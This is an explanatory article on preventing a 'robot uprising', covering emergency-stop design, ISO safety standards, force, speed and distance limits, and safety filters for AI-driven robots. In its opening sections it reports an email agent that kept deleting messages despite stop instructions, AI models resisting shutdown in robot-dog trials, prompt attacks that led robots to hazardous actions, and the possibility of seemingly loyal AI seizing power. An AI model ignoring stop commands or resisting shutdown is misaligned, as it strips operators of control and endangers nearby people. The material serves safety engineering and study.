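# Preventing a robot uprising: how people keep control of robots in practice

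## What a robot uprising would be, and what human control means

A robot uprising is a revolt of machines against the people they serve. The idea and the word "robot" both come from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920), in which a factory sells artificial workers to the whole world. The workers eventually organise, seize the weapons, railways and radio stations, and begin killing off humanity. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the name, according to Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022). The Czech word *robota* means forced labour.

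Real robots have so far caused smaller problems. They drop things, fall over, hit people who stand in the wrong place, and occasionally follow commands from unauthorized people. Factories, hospitals and armies control them with hardware, software, supervision and law, and many of these methods are older than the AI in the newest robots. How well the methods would work against something like Čapek's revolt depends on what counts as an uprising and what people mean by control.

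### What would count as an uprising

A robot uprising would involve many robots acting together against the will of the people entitled to direct them, on a plan that comes from the robots' own software rather than from a person steering them. The people entitled to direct them are the owner, the operator or, in an army, the lawful chain of command. The software may run inside each robot or on a server that controls them all.

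Most of the events that newspapers report as "killer robots" fall well short of an uprising. In November 2023 a robotic arm at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check the machine. Police said it only moved boxes onto pallets and had no advanced AI, according to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). Security video showed him holding a box near the arm, and the box had probably triggered it. His death was an accident in which the arm ran its ordinary routine with him in its path.

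A hijacked robot comes closer to an uprising. The German security firm Think Awesome found that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree had shipped its Go1 robot dog with a remote connection that customers didn't know about. Anyone with the right key could reach all the dogs on that network and view their camera feeds (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 408*). An intruder who could also steer the dogs could make many of them act together against their owners' wishes, but the plan would be a human's. The owners would regain control once the manufacturer shut the intruder out, a remedy that wouldn't exist in an uprising because no intruder would be controlling the robots.

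An army of obedient robots in the hands of a usurper would be very dangerous, but it would not be an uprising, because the robots would be doing what their commander told them to do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might seize a state, observes that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to go along with them. Robots that fully replaced the soldiers could obey a single person, who would no longer need willing supporters. Čapek's play makes the same distinction. Before anyone on stage speaks of a revolt, a newspaper reports that robot soldiers have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians in occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders.

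The boundary between a coup and an uprising is not perfectly clear, because a coup could turn into an uprising partway through. Forethought points out that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and that those systems might later take power for themselves.

Industry already runs enough robots for an uprising, since there are millions of them, but acting together would be much harder because most share no plan and have no means of forming one. Domin, the general manager in the play, also sees coordination as the danger. He proposes to replace the universal robots with "National Robots", built in a separate factory in each country and speaking different languages, so that they could never understand one another. Minutes later a colleague hands him the robots' printed call to kill all mankind, which has arrived on the mail boat. Forethought's advice that governments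 buy military AI from several independent suppliers is similar to Domin's plan, but it is meant to be followed before an uprising starts.

No known event has met all three conditions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted in September. AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Models have improved since the report appeared, so its conclusion needs regular checking.

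### What control consists of

The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* quotes Čapek as saying of his play that a product of the human brain had escaped "the control of human hands". In practice, control of a robot consists of five abilities: to set its task, to see what it is doing, to stop it, to correct it, and to hold someone answerable for what it does. People often have some of these without the others.

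To set a robot's task, people need a way to give it instructions, such as speech or a keyboard. The robot also has to accept instructions only from the right people and do what those people meant.

To control a robot, people need to see who is near it as well as what it is doing. In September 2026 a palletising robot at a food factory, also in Goseong, developed a fault during a test. Staff stopped it, dealt with the fault, told the workers to leave the area and restarted it. They appear to have missed a man who was still inside, tidying goods on a pallet, and he died four days later, according to a Korean news report by Seol (2026), *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*. The staff were able to stop the robot, and had just done so, but they didn't have a clear view of the space around it.

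The ability to stop a robot can also fail if the command has to pass through the AI that is misbehaving. In early 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched a software agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) delete her emails in bulk. It carried on despite her repeated instructions to stop, until she did what Fortune (2026) called "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug". A spoken "stop" to a robot can fail in the same way, but a switch on the power supply to its motors bypasses the AI.

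After stopping a robot, people correct it by changing it so that it does not do the same thing again. If the robot runs a fixed program, an engineer can find the faulty line and rewrite it. A large AI model has no single faulty line to rewrite, so its maker has to retrain it or add an external check, and then test whether the change worked. Users also need to be able to correct a robot while it is working. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* stresses that people must keep the ability to override or alter what humanoid robots do as the robots gain autonomy.

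Answerability applies only after harm is done, but it helps prevent harm because a company that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to fit a stop button and repair faults. For AI-driven robots, it is the least settled of the five. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) asks who takes the blame for an injury: the user who gave the command, the company that built the body, or the firm that trained the AI model. Barez, who researches AI governance at Oxford, finds that product liability and consumer protection law have not yet been tested on such cases.

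### From an instruction to a movement

Where people can step in depends on how a robot turns an instruction into motion. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some degree of automatic control. Its sensors supply readings, its control system selects an action, and its actuators (motors and other moving parts) carry it out. Many robots do this without AI, according to Stanford University's review. The newest ones add a robot foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data to turn camera images and instructions into plans or movements.

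One current example is Gemini Robotics 2, a family of such models from Google DeepMind. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes their use on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik. Suppose someone tells a robot of this kind to clear the table.

The instruction goes first to a planner. In Gemini Robotics 2, the planner is itself a foundation model, which processes the camera images along with the words. It has to identify the table, the cups and plates on it, and perhaps a phone that should not go in the sink. It then breaks the job into steps, such as picking up the blue cup and carrying it to the sink, and tracks progress so that the robot can repeat a step that fails. Parada says such jobs take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

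Another foundation model produces the movement for each step. Engineers call it a vision-language-action model because it takes in images and words and outputs motor commands, such as leaning forward, reaching, and opening or closing the fingers. Some makers use a single model for both planning and movement.

The motion controller runs below the AI models and is conventional control software. It works with weights, forces and joint angles, and contains nothing about cups. It converts the intended movement into a force for each joint, reads the joint sensors and adjusts, typically hundreds of times a second. A humanoid keeps its balance in the same way while it reaches. Finally, the actuators turn the joints. The hand on Apollo 2 alone has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The cup leaves the table, the cameras register the change, and the planner goes on to the next item.

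The safety controller is separate from this chain. It consists of simple, separately certified hardware and software that can slow or stop the robot whatever the main software commands. Its few, simple inputs are whether someone has pressed the emergency stop, how fast an arm is moving, and whether a person has come too close. It has no model of objects or tasks, so a mistaken plan or a cleverly worded instruction can't mislead it. Barez argues for this separation and wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong. Developers also try to make the AI models safer, and Google DeepMind released safety tests with Gemini Robotics 2. But a safer model is still part of the chain that may be at fault. Cheaper robots often have no certified safety controller.

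Older industrial robots have a much shorter chain. George Devol and Joseph Engelberger devised the Unimate, often considered the first industrial robot arm, in 1959, and it was first used successfully at a General Motors diecasting plant, according to *OUTPUT*, a paper on choreography with industrial robots. Such arms repeat a sequence of positions that a programmer has stored. For one to clear a table, someone would have to fix the position of every cup beforehand, and the gripper would miss a cup that stood ten centimetres to the left. Because the movements are fixed, an engineer can work out where the arm will go before it starts and put a fence around that space. Barez notes that industrial safety standards developed on this basis, and Parada observes that most robots today still follow a fixed program or a remote operator.

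Robots that ran fixed programs could still harm people. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) opens with the death of Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford factory in Michigan, on 25 January 1979. Robots there fetched parts from shelves. When the automated inventory system had a problem, Williams went into the racks to get parts by hand, and a robot's arm struck and killed him. Still, the danger was in a known place, and a locked gate could have kept him out.

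A foundation model removes that certainty. Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026) reported that an AI-powered humanoid walked down New York's packed Fifth Avenue on 3 December 2026. People can't fence off a robot that is walking through a crowd. The models behind such robots also have far less training data than chatbots. According to Stanford University's review, a language model trains on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded task attempts. A robot that leaves the laboratory is therefore likely to meet situations that its training didn't cover.

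### Error, misuse and opposition

Control can fail because the robot makes a mistake (error), because the wrong person directs it (misuse), or because its own AI works against its operators (opposition).

Error covers faults in a robot's sensors, its software and the way people have set it up. In October 2026 Unitree unveiled the H2-X, a humanoid that the company says can kick in a car door and lift the front of a vehicle. The next day, during a kung fu demonstration at a conference in Hangzhou, it failed a side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). A machine that strong could injure a bystander even without hostile software. Error is also by far the best documented of the three. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019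 in which robots injured their operators, 355 of them in manufacturing.

Misuse includes both the hijacked dog and the usurper's army, and it does not require tampering with the hardware. Barez and colleagues used only text prompts to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things, although the same systems readily rejected openly malicious commands.

Opposition describes what an AI system does and doesn't imply hatred or consciousness. The most direct example comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, an AI model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

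How much such results prove is disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical critique, examines a related study of thirteen AI models by Schlatter and colleagues and attributes the resistance largely to one model, Grok 4. On this reading, most of the results from the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The critique also questions whether resistance in some tests implies resistance when a catastrophe is at stake. Ten trials with one robot dog are too few to show how common the behaviour is, but they show that it can happen in a physical robot, which is reason enough to plan for it.

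Only opposition can grow into an uprising, and only if many robots oppose their operators together. But an operator whose robot will not stop may be unable to tell which kind of failure is happening. Yue's email agent may have lost track of her instruction, which would be an error, or it may have ranked its task above her instruction, which would be closer to opposition. People therefore need to check whether each control measure still works when the robot errs, when the wrong person directs it, and when its own AI works against its operators. A password on the command channel can keep strangers from directing the robot, but it does not prevent a fall. Safety training may prevent many of the AI model's mistakes, but it offers little protection if the model is working against the people who trained it.

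## Stopping a robot in an emergency

The first control measure that people working near a robot usually learn is the red emergency stop button. Pressing it halts the machine and overrides whatever else the machine is doing. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard better known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop and that the stop work at all times. The machine must then stay stopped until a person resets it.

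Engineers have long known how to meet these requirements on a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. They are harder to meet on a walking robot, because it falls over when its motors lose power.

### From the button to the halt

On a typical industrial robot, current runs through the emergency stop button on two separate wires while the machine is working. Pressing the button forces both contacts apart, which interrupts the current and stops the robot. Engineers wire it this way so that a cut cable also stops the robot. If the button had to send a stop signal, a broken wire could disable it without anyone noticing.

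The wires lead to the safety controller, which stops the robot if either loses current. If only one does, a contact has probably stuck, and the controller blocks a restart until someone repairs it. To stop the robot, the controller opens two switches placed one after the other on the motors' power supply, so the circuit still breaks if one jams. Many modern motor drives have a built-in version of this cutoff called "safe torque off", which leaves the electronics running but prevents the motor from producing force.

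The brakes work on the same principle as the button. Springs press them onto the joints, and an electromagnet holds them off while the power is on. When the power goes off, the springs clamp the joints and hold the arm in place. Some parts may need to stay powered. ISO 13850 gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which would drop its workpiece if the stop switched it off. The stop must also not make it harder to free someone who is trapped. Afterwards, a person has to release the button by hand, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

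The robot's main software has no part in this chain, because the fault that made the robot dangerous might also prevent the software from responding to the button. The main software is also too large, and changes too often, to test exhaustively, whereas engineers can check how a safety controller responds to each of its few inputs.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three types of stop. In a category 0 stop, as Schneider Electric defines it, power to the actuators goes off immediately and the machine stops without control. In a category 1 stop, which is controlled, the motors keep their power while they slow the machine and lose it once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

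ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, since a fault or stray command could make a machine that still has power move again. The engineering guide *Stop Categories* notes that one Canadian standard, CSA C22.2 No. 301, also permits category 2. The guide says category 2 is likely the best choice for normal stops on machines that need power to stay in a safe state, which include standing humanoids.

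### How often a stop may fail

Any circuit can fail, so the standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to do its job when someone needs it. The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 1 year of continuous running |
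| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | about 11 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 38 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | about 114 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | about 1,140 years |

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), written for the German accident insurers, explains that engineers choose a level by judging whether the likely injury would heal, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether someone could get out of the way. The function needs level e if the injury would be permanent or fatal, people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and escape is scarcely possible. If the first two conditions hold but people have a realistic chance of escape, level d is enough. Those two conditions will often hold for a heavy humanoid among workers, so the choice between d and e depends largely on whether people could dodge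 it.

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to reach at least level c, even though the standards class it as a supplement to guards and other safeguards. Hauke and colleagues explain that the stop has to be reliable because people reach for the button when a guard has failed or someone has bypassed it.

The failure rate covers the whole chain from button to motor, so engineers add up the failure rates of its parts. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a machine with 20 buttons and 50 motor drives. Nobody knows in advance which button a person will press or where the person in danger will be standing, so the engineers assume the worst position, where three drives could hurt someone. They then add the rates for one button, the control logic and those three drives. On a humanoid, almost every joint could add to that total. A shared switch that cuts the power to all the joints leaves far fewer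 rates to add.

Small failure rates add up across many machines. If 500 robots ran round the clock and their emergency stops failed at the highest rate level d allows, about four stops a year would fail dangerously. A failed stop does harm only if someone needs it before a test reveals the fault, so testing the buttons regularly reduces the risk.

A performance level also doesn't measure whether stopping is safe. A circuit that meets level e could cut the power as designed and still cause a humanoid to fall onto the person who pressed the button.

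### Why a walking robot cannot simply lose power

A humanoid stays upright because its motion controller keeps correcting the forces in its legs, and a category 0 stop ends those corrections. ISO's draft standard 25785-1, *Robotics*, is still in committee. It is meant for industrial robots of this type, which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, a director at the standards body ASTM International, ranks stability as the top safety concern for humanoids and finds that no current standard fully addresses it.

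An emergency stop that makes a humanoid robot fall conflicts with two requirements of ISO 13850: the stop must not create additional hazards, and nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. A worker who sees a humanoid's arm swinging towards a kneeling colleague has to think first, because pressing the button might make the whole robot fall on the colleague.

By a rough calculation, if a robot's power is cut at once, its head could hit a person standing half a metre away about 0.65 seconds later, moving at about 1.4 metres per second. This assumes that the robot is 1.75 metres tall, weighs 70 kilograms spread evenly along its height, and is already leaning 5 degrees towards the person. It also assumes that the robot's brakes lock its joints, so it topples like a post. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react, which leaves about 0.4 seconds to step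 aside. If nothing is in the way, the head hits the floor after about 1.25 seconds at about 7 metres per second. The fall releases about 600 joules, as much as a 20-kilogram sack dropped from three metres. A robot without brakes would fold at the knees instead and might land closer to its own feet.

If the same robot instead takes two seconds to sit down before its power goes off, its head comes down by perhaps 70 centimetres, at an average of 35 centimetres per second, and stays roughly above its feet. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that brakes within 0.3 seconds travels another 15 centimetres. This is far better than the fall for a person standing beside the robot.

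The descent carries a risk, however, because the motors stay live for two more seconds. If the software that moves the arm is at fault, the arm could travel two metres in that time. If the robot is already pressing someone against a wall, it may keep pressing for those two seconds. A designer could cut power to the arms at once and keep only the legs powered, but the robot might then drop whatever it was carrying, and the sudden shift in weight could unbalance it.

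Holding still takes less time than sitting. A standing robot can freeze almost immediately, while one in mid-stride must first put its foot down, which might take half a second. But the robot then needs power and working balance software for as long as it stands, so holding still is effectively a category 2 stop. It suits a short pause while someone walks past. Lying down leaves the robot with the least distance to fall, but it takes longer than sitting and needs clear floor. All of these methods require the robot's joints and balance software to work during the stop, whereas a category 0 stop only requires a switch to open.

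### Digit 5

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot that carries containers in warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication between the two failed, the robot fell.

In March 2025 Agility Robotics announced a version of Digit with the safety controller moved on board. The controller met performance level d, and the robot had a stop button on its body and a category 1 stop. When someone presses the button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility did not consider this enough to protect people nearby and kept the robots behind physical barriers.

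Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is the first version meant to work without those barriers. Agility says the robot watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*). In the company's video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the robot's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects.

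A robot that sits down before a person arrives has little distance left to fall, so cutting its power is much less dangerous. But the robot has to detect the person first, which Digit 5 does with AI algorithms running on an Nvidia computer. If the sensors miss someone, that person's safety still depends on somebody pressing a button. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that a software-based safety mechanism drives the robot's response, and that legged humanoids remain less predictable, and riskier near people, than similar robots on wheels.

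There is not yet enough operating experience to show how reliable these stops are. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models worked behind barriers. Even if a stop had never failed in that time, the usual statistics would show only, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in about 22,000 hours, which is level a. Claims of level d or e therefore have to rest on component data and circuit design. Customers will begin to add experience with Digit 5 after it ships in 2027.

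### Who can reach the button

In 1981 a robot arm at a Japanese plant crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had climbed over its safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but according to Posch, Urada's colleagues did not know that and could only watch until someone managed to switch the machine off.

A robot that walks around is harder to stop in an emergency, because a button on the wall stays behind when the robot leaves the room, and people have to come within range of the robot's arms to press a button on its body. Agility therefore also supplies a wireless pendant, a handheld control with its own emergency stop. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that, for Digit 5, the company has brought in FORT Robotics, whose safety pendant lets a manager stop a robot from a distance. A pendant helps only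 if the person holding it is watching, so other workers still need a button they can reach themselves.

Workers also need to know what each button stops. ISO 13850 calls this the button's span of control, which may cover part of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines. Where there is more than one span of control, the standard requires that people be able to identify which one each button has. A sign next to the button is enough for fixed machines, but when several identical humanoids are walking about, the worker has to match the pendant to the right robot in a hurry. Stopping all of them at once needs further arrangements.

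A wireless stop needs an equivalent of the constant current in a wired stop circuit. The handheld pendant can send a short message many times a second, and the robot stops when the messages cease. If the pendant sent ten messages a second and the robot stopped after missing three (both assumed figures), it would begin to stop within about a third of a second of losing contact. The robot therefore stops whether someone presses the button, the battery runs flat or the radio fails.

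A robot that stops when it loses its signal will also stop when nothing is wrong, for instance when it walks behind a steel rack that blocks the signal. Operators who lose an hour a day to such stops may be tempted to lengthen the time limit for a lost signal or disable it. The stop also has to be gentle, because it can happen anywhere at any moment. Digit now makes a controlled stop when communication fails.

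Voice commands are a poor substitute for a stop button, partly because outsiders can trigger them too, as *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) found in simulations.

### When permission is withdrawn mid-task

Sometimes a robot has to stop even though nobody is in danger. A supervisor may cancel a job, or the owner may discover that the person who ordered it had no right to. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, because a safe action can still be unauthorized.

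Software can often cancel an operation and restore the earlier state, but a robot that has lifted a box off a shelf can't do that, and stopping halfway may be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose Digit 5, which can lift about 23 kilograms, is holding a full container at chest height when its permission ends. If it opens its grippers, the container falls. If it freezes, its motors have to hold the weight until someone comes, and its battery lasts only 90 minutes. If it finishes the delivery, it carries out an order that no longer has anyone's approval.

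Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define approved exit states in advance. The plan might be to back away if the robot has not yet gripped the container, and to lower it onto the nearest approved surface if it has. If a worker is holding the other side, the robot might keep its grip until the worker confirms that they are supporting the weight. Existing industrial conventions for machine states may cover some of these exits, but Gill-Lakhowal advises checking. Engineers can test the plan by withdrawing permission at random points in the task and comparing what the robot does with what people approved. They should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuators.

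An exit plan needs a time limit. If the AI model can decide for itself that it is "nearly finished", it can keep working indefinitely, by mistake or on purpose. With a limit of, say, ten seconds to put the container down, the safety controller can start a category 1 stop when the time runs out, wherever the container is. The emergency stop has to override the exit plan from the start, because the robot's arm may be crushing someone who can't wait for it to put the container down.

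### Testing the stop against error, misuse and opposition

A hardware stop is very effective against error. It works whether the robot has mistaken a hand for a cup or its main program has crashed, because the circuit responds only to the button. A stop that runs through the AI's own software can handle the mistaken hand if the model still processes the command correctly, but it probably can't handle the crash. Even with a hardware stop, a walking robot still has to lower itself to the ground, and it may fall if the error is in its balance software.

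An emergency stop protects against some kinds of misuse but not others. An intruder who has taken over a robot's main software can't prevent a bystander from stopping it with a hardware button. The intruder can't restart it remotely either, because a person has to release the button by hand. With a software stop, the intruder may be able to block the stop and restart the robot remotely. A hardware button protects less if the intruder can reprogram the safety controller over the network or forge the pendant's messages. It doesn't protect at all if someone who wants to misuse the robot has possession of it, because that person can remove the button or keep everyone else away from it. An emergency stop also has no password, since anyone must be able to use it, so a malicious person can press it too. Stopping a fixed arm this way wastes time, but a humanoid that falls without power could injure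 someone.

A stop that runs through the AI's own software offers little protection if the AI is working against it, because the AI could ignore the command or change the program that handles it. Experiments have already shown some AI models interfering with their own shutdown. A hardware stop doesn't need the AI's cooperation, because once its switches are open, no output from the AI can move the motors.

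A category 1 stop partly loses this advantage, because the robot's own software usually controls the descent. The safety controller can limit the risk with a timer that cuts the power after two seconds, whether or not the robot has sat down. A shorter timer would cause more falls in ordinary use, and a longer one would give a hostile system more time to move. When the AI itself may be the problem, a fall is often the lesser danger, so it would make sense to fit a second control that cuts the power at once, for use by people standing well clear.

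An AI system that opposed its operators could also act before anyone pressed the button, by keeping the robot away from people who carry pendants or behaving normally until nobody was close enough to intervene. An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger in time and can reach the control, so ISO 13850 forbids using it as a substitute for other safeguards.

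## Limiting how fast, how hard and where a robot can move

Limits on a robot's speed, force and location don't depend on someone paying attention, as an emergency stop does, because they restrict what the robot can do before anything goes wrong. They range from steel fences to boundaries stored in software. The weaker limits usually leave the robot more useful, but they depend on more things working. Unlike a fence, which only has to stay standing, a software boundary needs correct position readings and a controller that acts on them.

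### Fences, weak motors and force limits

A fence keeps people out of the robot's reach, and an interlock, a switch on the gate, cuts power to the motors when someone opens it. Some workplaces instead use a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone reaches through. The curtain must be far enough away that the robot stops before a hand can reach it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 2 metres per second as the speed of a reaching arm, so a robot that takes 0.4 seconds to stop needs its curtain at least 80 centimetres away.

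A robot behind a fence can be as fast and strong as its owner likes, but it can't work with people, and every dropped part halts production while someone goes in. That gives workers a reason to bypass the fence. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed the safety rail around a robot to clear scrap metal from the floor, instead of using the interlocked gate. The back end of the robot crushed him. Posch reports that he had apparently thought the back end was safe, and that he had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

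Another approach is to build the robot too light and weak to do much damage. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition defines a "Class I" robot as one whose arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kilograms) and moves at no more than 25 centimetres per second. At those limits the moving arm has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, as much as an apple dropped from 30 centimetres. The toppling humanoid in the earlier calculation released about 600 joules. If the motors and gears can't exceed the limits, no software fault or intruder can make the robot exceed them. But such a robot can do only light work. Digit 5, for example, needs more than four times the Class I force to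 hold a full container.

A stronger robot can work near people if it limits the force of any contact. Sensors in the joints measure the load, and the safety controller stops the arm when the load is too high. ISO 10218 now lists the highest acceptable force and pressure for different parts of the body, and the installer has to measure what the robot exerts. The standard distinguishes between a blow the person can recoil from and contact that traps them, such as an arm pinning a hand to a table.

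A force limit also implies a speed limit, because a moving arm can't stop the instant it touches someone. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the conversion, which treats the body as a spring that has to absorb the energy of the collision:

v_max = F_max × √((1/m_r + 1/m_h) / k)

Here F_max is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of that part of the body, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part (how heavy each one is in the collision). Suppose F_max is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms and the body part's is 40. The arm may then move at up to 0.31 metres per second, about a fifth of walking speed. If a load raises the robot's effective mass to 20 kilograms, the speed limit falls to 0.24 metres per second.

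Moel (2020) points out in *How Collaborative is your Robot?* that robots that rely on force limits therefore give up speed and payload. Moel was writing for Veo Robotics, which sold a competing method, but the formula supports the point. Force limits also depend on what the robot is holding. An arm that is harmless when holding a sponge can injure someone at the same force when holding a screwdriver, because the tip concentrates the force on a small area. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", since the arm alone doesn't determine whether the work is safe.

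### Keeping a safe distance

A heavy or fast robot can still share a space with people if it slows down as they approach and stops before they can touch it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a setup in which a laser scanner monitors two areas around a robot arm. The arm runs at full speed while both areas are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the outer one, and stops when they enter the inner one.

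The inner boundary has to lie far enough out to cover everything that can close the gap before the robot is at rest. ISO published a formula for this protective separation distance in 2016, in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and has since taken it into ISO 10218:2025. Fraunhofer's *User Manual* (2021) for a planning tool gives it as:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The figures in the table are for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is approaching them at 1 metre per second. The robot brakes evenly and takes 0.3 seconds to stop once the brakes act. The reaction time is the delay between the sensor detecting the person and the brakes acting.

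| Term | Meaning | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot is at rest | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
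| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | 2.23 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance the robot must keep from a person, mostly because the person keeps walking. Half a second is a realistic delay if an AI model has to find the person in a camera image. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), an object detector took 0.46 seconds to process two camera views on a laptop's graphics chip.

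Slowing the robot shortens the distance. At 0.5 metres per second, a limit that China recommends, the first column's total falls to 0.79 metres if the robot brakes equally hard. A humanoid may need much more room if it has to finish sitting down before the person arrives. If sitting takes two seconds and the humanoid stops moving forward as quickly as the robot in the table, the distance is about 3.9 metres, which is wider than most warehouse aisles.

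Figures for real industrial arms are close to those in the table's first column. Moel estimated from manufacturers' stopping data that a typical arm can run at full speed while people stay about 1.5 metres away, but has to slow down or stop once they come within about a metre.

The formula is meant for people approaching at walking speed. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, still assumes 1.6 metres per second, even for newer sensors that monitor a space in three dimensions. Someone running at 4 metres per second would need a distance of 2.15 metres, so with only the 1.19 metres calculated for walking, they could reach the robot before it stopped.

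Keeping this distance can greatly reduce how much work a robot does. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm moving parts beside a person for just over four hours. With standard monitoring, the arm averaged 15% of its programmed speed and completed 41 laps of its task.

### Forbidden zones

Engineers can also define areas the robot must not enter, such as a workbench, or a single area it must not leave. The safety controller compares the robot's position with the stored boundaries and stops the robot before it crosses one. The robot can still use the rest of its space. Hartmann and colleagues note that since 2025, ISO 10218 has also covered boundaries that change while the robot works, so a zone can close when someone steps into it and reopen when they leave.

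A forbidden zone is the weakest of these limits because it protects people only where someone expected them to be. It also depends on the controller having the robot's correct position. The controller can calculate this from the joint angles for an arm bolted to the floor, but a mobile robot has to estimate where it is in the building. If that estimate is off by 30 centimetres, every boundary shifts by the same amount.

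### Correcting a movement instead of stopping it

A robot can often keep people safe without stopping, by slowing down slightly or moving its elbow out of the way. A control barrier function is a mathematical rule for finding such small corrections. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory.

The designer first defines a safe set, which contains every state the robot is allowed to be in. A function h of the robot's state is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For avoiding collisions, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin.

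The robot then has to obey a condition on how fast h changes:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and rises with h, so h may fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves it. Some earlier methods allowed no decrease in h anywhere, which would stop a robot from approaching a table even from across the room.

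Many times a second, a program called a safety filter checks the command that the robot's main software has planned. If the command meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does.

The simplest case is a robot moving straight towards a wall. Let h be the distance left, d, and let α(h) be 2h. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 2d, with d in metres and v in metres per second. The robot may move at up to 1 metre per second when it is half a metre from the wall, and at up to 0.2 when it is 10 centimetres away. If the main software commands 0.8 metres per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the robot is 40 centimetres from the wall, then gradually slows the robot. A robot that moves exactly at the limit halves its remaining distance every 0.35 seconds and never touches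 the wall.

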